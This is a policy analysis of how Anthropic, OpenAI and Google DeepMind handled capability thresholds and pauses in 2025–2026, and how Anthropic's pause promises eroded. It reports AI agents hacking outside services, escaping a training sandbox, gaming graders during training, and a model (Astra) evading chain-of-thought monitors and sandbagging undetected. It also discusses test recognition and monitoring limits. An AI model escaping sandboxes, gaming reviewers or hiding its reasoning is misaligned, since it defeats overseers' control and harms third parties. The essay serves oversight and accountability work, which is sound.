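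A doubling of progress is also much harder to reach than it sounds. The normal ninefold gain in the policy's example combines three times as much computing power with a threefold gain from better algorithms. If computing power still only tripled in a year of 81-fold progress, algorithms would have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

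Researchers would have to speed up even more, as Ajeya Cotra of METR explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She assumes for simplicity that progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If computing power stays the same, researchers must then do nine times as much work to make algorithms improve three times as fast, and Cotra puts the range at four to nine times. Because good ideas get harder to find, she thinks that sustaining double the normal pace now takes about ten times as much work.

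On these assumptions, AI could make Anthropic's researchers eight times as productive without meeting the threshold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI has already made them about twelve times as productive. Cotra's calculation is rough, and people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them, but the staff's estimate is at least as high as one would expect if overall progress had doubled.

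### When was the threshold met?

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR saw a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. On the policy's ninefold baseline, this would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. METR considered an early crossing plausible, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

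Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's inside investigation, which ran into October, found that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year before (AP, 2026). But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's uncertainty ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. With a baseline of a ninefold gain a year, that range implies a yearly gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold.

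Anthropic and METR also had to work out how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October. On 6 November Cotra, who had not worked on the investigation or seen the unpublished evidence, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

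Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the information could speed up other AI developers. That concern is legitimate and will probably grow, because the best evidence that AI is speeding up research may also show competitors how to speed up their own.

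Zinner traces how quickly Anthropic's account changed that autumn across three versions of the prospectus for its public share sale. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

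One day earlier, Anthropic had said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. This rule is sensible because measurements describe research that has already happened, so a company that waits for them will always be somewhat late. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or when it expected them.

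Whether Anthropic recognised the threshold in time depends on when its models crossed it. If its forecast is right and current models are still below the threshold, Anthropic was slightly early. If its models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, Anthropic was about four months late and had released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 in the meantime. Even with inside access, METR couldn't determine which was true.

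### Why an expensive threshold is hard to admit to

Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds could have forced the company to stop. Those thresholds called for protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to achieve that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work so severely that it would amount to a pause. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would reach such a threshold within two years.

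Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to find that the models lacked those abilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments. He was defending a policy change he had led, so he had an interest in showing that the old rules worked badly. But he also took part in this work at Anthropic, so his admission is better evidence than an outsider's suspicion.

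The pressure can distort a decision even if everyone is honest. Let *p* be the chance that a model has crossed a threshold, *C* the loss from stopping if it has not, and *D* the extra harm from carrying on if it has. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *D*). If *D* is 99 times *C*, the developer should stop once *p* passes 1%. But if the developer bears all of *C* and only a hundredth of *D*, its own interests favour carrying on until *p* reaches about 50%. It can delay stopping without lying about the evidence, by asking for one more test.

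Version 3.0 removed much of this pressure by making the consequences of crossing a threshold less severe. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise that Anthropic would not follow in practice. In their view, retaining the promise and then using its escape clause would have given Anthropic another bad incentive, to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot.

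But if a company finds it easy to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, crossing it may also have little effect. In November, under the new policy, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for automated research, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that lower stakes make honesty easier. The policy may not be the only reason, though, because Anthropic made the admission in a prospectus, where a company has strong legal reasons not to hide a material fact from investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

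Another remedy is to keep the consequences and have an outside evaluator judge whether the danger has arrived, since the evaluator doesn't lose revenue when a developer stops. But Anthropic's policy leaves the final decision inside the company. Anthropic does share the complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading. This may deter outright concealment, though the employees are under some of the same pressure.

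### When a model may know it is being tested

Judging whether a model would deliberately cause harm is harder than judging what it can do. In its August report, Anthropic draws evidence from its experience with earlier models, training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It considers some of this evidence only moderately strong on its own, but concludes from all of it that severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed is "very unlikely".

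Jurkovic and colleagues at METR found this reasoning much less convincing in their October review. They accepted the low rating but thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose.

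METR's objection is a serious problem for a plan to stop later. If today's models are safe mainly because they are weak, Anthropic will have to notice when that changes, and METR doubts the methods it would use. Anthropic anticipates part of this problem in its policy. Developers can at first rely heavily on a model's limited abilities to argue that it is safe, but Anthropic expects them to need other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

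A model that recognises a test can undermine much of that other evidence. It may behave well because it is being watched, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic treats sandbagging as a separate threat in its August report, and warns in its policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

A test becomes much weaker even if dangerous models recognise it only some of the time. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and its test exposes 90% of dangerous models that don't recognise it. If no model ever recognises the test, passing it lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. If dangerous models recognise it half the time and then behave perfectly, passing lowers the chance only to about 6%. If they recognise it 90% of the time, the chance after a pass is still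 about 9%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. These figures are invented, but a real developer would also have to guess the recognition rate, because it sees only the cases where a model reveals that it has recognised the test.

More realistic tests would help, and so would tools for inspecting a model's internal activity, which Anthropic plans to use in its alignment assessments. Monitoring real use also helps, because it doesn't depend on fooling the model with an artificial situation. But it finds a problem only after the model has started causing it, sometimes months later, as with the intrusion of January 2026.

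### Leaving a margin for error

Developers can answer many of these worries by stopping well before the dangerous level. If they leave a large enough margin, their tests don't have to be precise. Engineers leave a similar margin when they build a bridge to carry several times its expected load.

Anthropic's original policy called for tests showing that a model would still be below a threshold after a sixfold increase in effective computing power, which combines the gains from computers and algorithms. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict one confidently. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It dropped the sixfold figure and asked for informal estimates of how much its models would improve, because the science of testing was not mature enough to support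 anything more exact.

Anthropic thought the risk was minimal at the time, because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. It added that precise predictions might become necessary later. By August 2026, it was warning that larger scale could bring sudden changes.

A margin also runs out faster when progress speeds up. At the policy's normal rate of a ninefold gain each year, a sixfold margin lasts almost ten months. At double speed it lasts less than five. Anthropic publishes its regular risk reports every three to six months, so even if a model is comfortably below a threshold in one report, its successor could be above it before the next. The policy requires a separate analysis within 30 days, but only after Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed.

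Early-warning thresholds work better if developers don't have to predict exactly how far away the danger is. A developer could set one at an ability that is easy to test and clearly not dangerous yet, and have it trigger modest precautions. Anthropic makes a similar suggestion in its current policy, where it writes that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" for automated research. It had not added them by July 2026, and it still listed that version of the policy as current on 2 December.

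Anthropic has downgraded early warnings before. Its first policy treated the ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company decided that the level of this ability it had originally specified didn't justify them, and made it a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. The entry-level researcher threshold lasted until February 2026. In both cases Anthropic may have learned that its first guess was too cautious, as one would expect if it deliberately set the thresholds early. But an early warning protects a developer only if the developer keeps it in place when a model approaches the threshold, even though the model doesn't seem dangerous yet.

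## What has happened when a threshold was reached?

Since May 2025, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reached capability thresholds or come close enough to trigger the companies' rules. In 2025 the companies released the models with added safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also held back releases and interrupted training, though accidents and faults in training prompted most of the interruptions.

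| Date | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | Kind of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was too weak to help make a biological weapon | Nothing | – | None |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Nothing | – | None |
| Mid-2025 | Two Google DeepMind models set off early-warning alerts | Nothing | – | None |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview was learning to cheat in training | One RL run, which restarted from an earlier point | Three days of training lost | Very short training delay |
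| April 2026 | Mythos Preview was very good at finding security flaws | General release | About two months | Withheld release |
| June 2026 | The US government issued an order | All access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days | Forced withdrawal |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and four other services | RL on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Training delay |
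| August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | Work on Astra that fell short of stricter security | Until each piece of work met the standard | Partial training delay and a later release |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during tests | Higher-risk RL and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, and longer for some RL | Partial training delay |
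| September 2026 | An OpenAI agent escaped a training sandbox | Training and testing of the most capable models | Unclear | Training delay |
| November 2026 | Anthropic adopted a higher safety standard | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Training delay |

### Safeguards first, then release

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it also introduced stronger protections against biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous answers and better security for the model's weights. Anthropic had prepared these safeguards in advance, so it didn't have to delay the launch. But almost a year later, it discovered that the filters had not covered contractors' conversations.

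According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also prepared early. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it set out stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, it treated the model as High, though it had no definite proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

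Google DeepMind's alerts are meant to go off before a model reaches a critical level of capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cyberattacks in mid-2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the alert for chemical and biological weapons that August. The company responded by testing more and speeding up its work on safeguards, and people could use both models.

All three companies acted without proof of danger, which counts in their favour. But a company whose safeguards are ready when it reaches a threshold doesn't have to choose between safety and speed, so these cases don't show how it would choose if they weren't ready.

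### Holding back Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release on 7 April 2026, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities". Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary because software companies needed time to prepare.

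The restriction lasted about two months. In June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, and one of its product managers, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic probably did more here than its policy required, because its written duty to delay concerns AI that can automate research, not AI that can hack. The delay also had a clear purpose, because each week gave the defenders who had access a longer head start. But Anthropic withheld only public access, and it went on to build more capable models.

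### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way of running code. Then it reviewed the remaining work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume.

OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. Until then, it had focused its monitoring on the training and internal use it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

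It now requires monitoring for all RL and evaluations with tools of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running these models, so over time it could easily cost more than a two-week pause.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Some training and evaluations already met the requirements, but on 18 August a significant number of other jobs were still waiting. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into secure environments first.

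The largest planned RL run stayed on hold after the two-week pause ended. Meanwhile, OpenAI used smaller training runs and evaluations to check its models' behaviour and its own safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September OpenAI said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, and two days later it released Astra.

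### Did the threshold or the incident cause the pause?

OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down. According to Axios, it also stressed that its new measures were part of a broader tightening as models became more capable, not just a reaction to the break-in.

The two-week RL pause looks mainly like a response to the Hugging Face incident. In September, OpenAI said it had paused after the incident to harden its training infrastructure. The slowdown had also begun before the finding about Astra. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

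The finding about Astra separately led OpenAI to suspend work on Astra that wasn't secure enough, monitor the model more widely and delay parts of its development and release. Both the finding and the incident probably contributed to the hold on the largest run, because the run was for future versions of Astra and OpenAI was also raising its standards for all such training. Without the incident, the finding would probably still have slowed Astra down. OpenAI would very likely have paused RL for two weeks even if Astra had turned out to be weaker.

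A capability threshold is supposed to make a company act before a model does any harm. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and it was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. The models that broke into five real services were therefore below the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI defines Critical by what a model can do to many well-defended systems, and a model can evidently cause trouble before it can do that.

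It is hard to say whether OpenAI carried out the halt that its framework calls for until the company has specified suitable safeguards for a Critical model. In August, OpenAI suspended only the work that fell short of its new security standard and continued some training of Astra. In its defence, it had found only that Astra might be Critical, and it began specifying the safeguards at once. The large run had been going for four days by the time OpenAI publicly confirmed the rating.

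A written threshold slowed OpenAI's development of Astra, a frontier model, though the company never stopped all work on it. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing progress on one of its own models because of cyber concerns. Anthropic's decision in April had affected only a model's release.

### The evidence for releasing Astra

Strong evidence supports Astra's Critical rating. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

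To release the model, OpenAI also had to show that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. On a set of attempts to talk the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. It also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers.

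OpenAI then tested whether Astra would misbehave without being asked. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident and added tempting but forbidden targets, known as honeypots. Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

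These results are less reassuring because OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Astra can control this reasoning better than Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes get past the monitors during sabotage tasks.

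Monitors would raise fewer flags if Astra behaved better or if it hid more. OpenAI points out that the evasion happened mainly when testers had asked for it. It found no sign of hidden messages in the model's reasoning and plans to develop checks that rely less on what the model writes. The honeypot result doesn't depend on the chain of thought in the same way, because it measures whether the model goes for a target. But a model that recognised the honeypot could have avoided it for that reason.

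Astra's greater ability also has to be weighed against its better behaviour. If a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but can do three times as much damage each time, the expected damage rises by half. OpenAI has good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, but much less evidence about whether the remaining risk is low enough. It released Astra four weeks after first concluding that the model might be Critical.

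Later in September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, again in response to an incident. An agent had escaped a training sandbox. The August security work may have made such escapes rarer or less harmful, but it evidently didn't end them.

### Anthropic's repairs

Anthropic disclosed a similar pause on 31 August, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two triggers. On 30 July the company reported three cases in which its models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because an outside tester's environment mistakenly had an internet connection. Then on 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

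Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, but only in the higher-risk training environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a pause in training unreleased models, which makes it sound larger than it was.

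During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that detects attempts to break out of a test. In evaluations, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic adapted it for training so that models would not learn to evade it. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

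Anthropic also revealed that it had interrupted its work after noticing in February that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that had no reviewer. The model was learning to please whoever might be grading it. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version that hadn't learned this habit, and changed the environments. The loss was small, but Anthropic caught the problem during training, when it was still easy to undo.

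By spring Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, though training may have continued. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating, and put each one back only after fixing it.

The July incidents followed the April freeze, and Anthropic suspects that flaws it had missed partly caused them. Its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some bad environments had escaped detection.

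Anthropic found some support for this suspicion when it deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and interfere with its own rewards. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. The comparison suggests that repairing bad environments can make the next model safer, so a pause spent on repairs can reduce the danger as well as postpone it. Anthropic adds that cheating in training isn't the only cause of misalignment.

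Around the same time as the freeze, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from pretraining and RL to safeguards and security. The product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had returned by early summer. This counts as a small, less obvious exit, because the company reassigned some of its staff but kept developing its models. The reassignment began before the July incidents, in response to Mythos's growing capabilities.

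### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

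Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the top American labs are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6–12 months. On those figures, Anthropic is giving up almost half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, or between an eighth and a quarter of a 6–12 month lead over a Chinese one.

Six weeks is little time for the work that has to be done. In Gan's scenario, a developer uses all its computing power for safety research, and at that rate six weeks would lower an 8% risk to just under 6%. Anthropic may achieve less because it is still serving customers. It could achieve more if it already knows which problems to fix. Better security for the weights, for example, requires engineering work rather than a scientific discovery.

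Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical staff had already switched to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These transfers may matter more than the six-week delay, because they continue until somebody reverses them, while the delay ends by itself.

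Anthropic had taken two other steps that news reports sometimes confused with the training delay. It had paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, because the classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) covers the training delay, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) covers the pause in releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on both but treats them as one decision.

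The pause in releases lasts until the classifiers meet Anthropic's standard, however long that takes, but the company itself decides when they do. The limit on employees' use addresses the danger inside the company, which withholding a release does not.

Anthropic's trial 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps develop the next one slows recursive self-improvement only slightly, and older models can continue to do research during the wait. Two weeks might be enough to run tests and notice obvious misbehaviour, but it would not have been enough to catch the January intrusion, which took Anthropic seven months to identify. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait four to six times as long.

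### Why did Anthropic wait?

Amodei says that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the training delay. If so, Anthropic did what Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, had asked for after the summer's pauses: "Next time let's do it proactively." But Anthropic had already had a series of incidents by then, and the delay may have been partly a response to what they had shown about its security and models.

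Anthropic had also announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Amodei doesn't mention this in his explanation of the delay, but it seems likely to have played a part. The threshold probably didn't oblige Anthropic to wait, because the company's main duty to delay applies only if it has a significant lead over every competitor, and Amodei describes the leading American companies as close together. If the threshold did influence the decision, Anthropic chose to delay without a clear duty to do so.

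Another possible influence is a discovery about encryption. Nolan reported that, over the weekend before the announcement, rumours spread that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating it. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Such a discovery is not a safety incident, so the confirmation doesn't contradict Amodei. Nobody has shown that the discovery influenced the delay, but the confirmation does show that Anthropic knew more about what its unreleased models could do than it had told the public.

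Anthropic was under pressure from its critics as well. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force it to act in ways that are not obvious. In November, Anthropic could have been doing the right thing to its own disadvantage, or circumstances could have forced it to delay. In either case it did delay, and no known rule or authority required it to.

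### A withdrawal by government order

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

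The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find too. It also argues that perfect protection against jailbreaks probably isn't possible today, so applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt" new releases.

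Anthropic may well have been right about this jailbreak. But its defence depended largely on marginal risk. It argued that its safeguards made the model's dangers comparable to those of models already on the market. A company could use the same argument against almost any halt as long as a competitor had a similar product. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it used a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts.

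Anthropic's own pauses developed over days or weeks, and the company decided what they covered. The order took effect immediately and removed a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people used. It shows that a company can withdraw a released model very quickly when forced to. It also shows that a forced halt can be poorly matched to the danger, because it removed a model from the market over a flaw the government had not publicly explained but left Anthropic free to train a more powerful one.

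OpenAI also came under government pressure in June, when officials asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A request leaves a company more choice than an order does, but a release restricted at the government's request is not a purely voluntary exit.

### Has any developer left the race?

No frontier developer is known to have left the race permanently. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some work by September, "but neither is stopping". Anthropic's pretraining delay is the longest planned interruption to training that either company has disclosed, and Amodei still opposes a general pause.

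OpenAI's handling of Astra is the closest example of a company acting on a plan to stop. OpenAI had defined the Critical level more than a year earlier, and when its tests suggested Astra was at that level, it suspended part of its work and delayed the model. But it continued the rest of the work, and the model was on sale within a month. Anthropic's November delay was longer, but the company hadn't announced in advance what would cause it.

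A short pause can be the right response if the danger has a clear cause that engineers can fix. OpenAI wanted better isolation for its research computers, Anthropic wanted classifiers that could stop an escape, and both had a reason to resume once they had built them. Nobody has yet reported a case in which a company reached a threshold, failed to find a satisfactory safeguard and stayed stopped, so we don't know what either company would do if it couldn't find one.

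Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions, and thought that companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's February rollback only in August, and of its summer pause only after most of the training had restarted, when it was too late to check what had stopped.

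Companies also choose which of these episodes to publish. Some may have paused at other times without telling anyone outside, since a company might not want its competitors to know that it had fallen behind. Some may also have received warnings and carried on as before, and they would have even less reason to publicise that.

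## What became of the earlier promises to pause?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It loosened the promise over the next two years and withdrew it in February 2026. As far as outsiders know, the promise never led to a pause.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic made the promise in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophic attack or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Each higher level required stronger security and stricter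 limits on use.

Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could improve its models faster than it could meet the safety procedures for them. If a test showed that a model was nearing the next level and the security for that level wasn't ready, the company would stop training and check whether the warning was real. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write a better one and resume training. Otherwise, training would stay stopped until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and senior staff would meet at once to decide whether to delete them.

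Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. It ruled out the argument from marginal risk, which holds that a model is acceptable if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Instead, it would compare the danger from its models with what people could do using search engines and textbooks. Even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

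In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic expected most amendments to be "incremental". A careful reader in 2023 would have known that the details could change, but would have had little reason to expect Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

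### A wider escape clause

Version 1.0 had one exception, for an "extreme emergency". In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced it with a much broader one.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct matters | A "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state | Any other frontier developer |
| What the other party is doing | Advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe is likely and imminent | Passing a capability threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards, so that it poses a serious risk to the world |
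| Why Anthropic could loosen its rules | AI would help to defend against the danger | Anthropic would add only a little to the risk |
| What Anthropic would have to do | Consult governments, and explain itself publicly as far as possible | Acknowledge the overall risk, and press the US government to regulate |

Competitors with weaker safeguards are far more common than rogue states about to destroy the world. Suppose another company had released an unfiltered model that could help make biological weapons. Version 1.0 would still have required Anthropic to protect its own model fully. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards by arguing that its model made little difference, an argument it had rejected a year earlier.

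Anthropic put the new clause in a footnote, but outsiders could find it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the two versions, quotes the clause. It also notes that the company had narrowed its aim from "containment", which included preventing a model from stealing its own weights, to security against theft by people.

The promise to pause remained in version 2.0. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic couldn't provide it, the company would not train any model that was equally or more capable until it could. But it wrote that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary", because it expected temporary measures to be enough.

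### Two smaller retreats

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard those protections had to meet. The standard had covered theft of the model weights by almost all of Anthropic's own employees, except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy excluded every "sophisticated" insider. It defined the term as anyone who had standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access, so an employee could qualify without any special skill.

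Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. These people were more likely to defeat a model's filters than to steal it, and few employees were in a position to steal the weights. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, welcomed the protections but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". He also doubted that the change was minor, since outsiders didn't know how many employees could get this kind of access.

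Anthropic's argument may be right, but it would have been more convincing several months earlier. Karnofsky later wrote that some people had understood the standard to cover skilled technical employees with authorised access to the weights, a requirement he thought was unrealistic in the time available. If they were right, Anthropic would probably have missed its own standard without the change.

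The other retreat was from Anthropic's 2023 promise to define the warning signs for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, so that it would always know what to look for next. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 2.1 of its policy, in March 2025. It explained that dangerous abilities don't come grouped in neat levels, and said it would instead review its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. On its website, Anthropic announced the new promise without mentioning the old one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the omission after the release of Opus 4, and later added that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, did discuss the change.

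This mattered less than some critics first thought, because the policy already contained thresholds for the next level, ASL-4, and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against them. The critics had accused Anthropic of releasing an ASL-3 model without having defined ASL-4, and one of them apologised. Anthropic had done roughly what it promised in 2023 for that model, but it no longer promised to do the same for later ones.

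### What the 2026 rewrite removed and added

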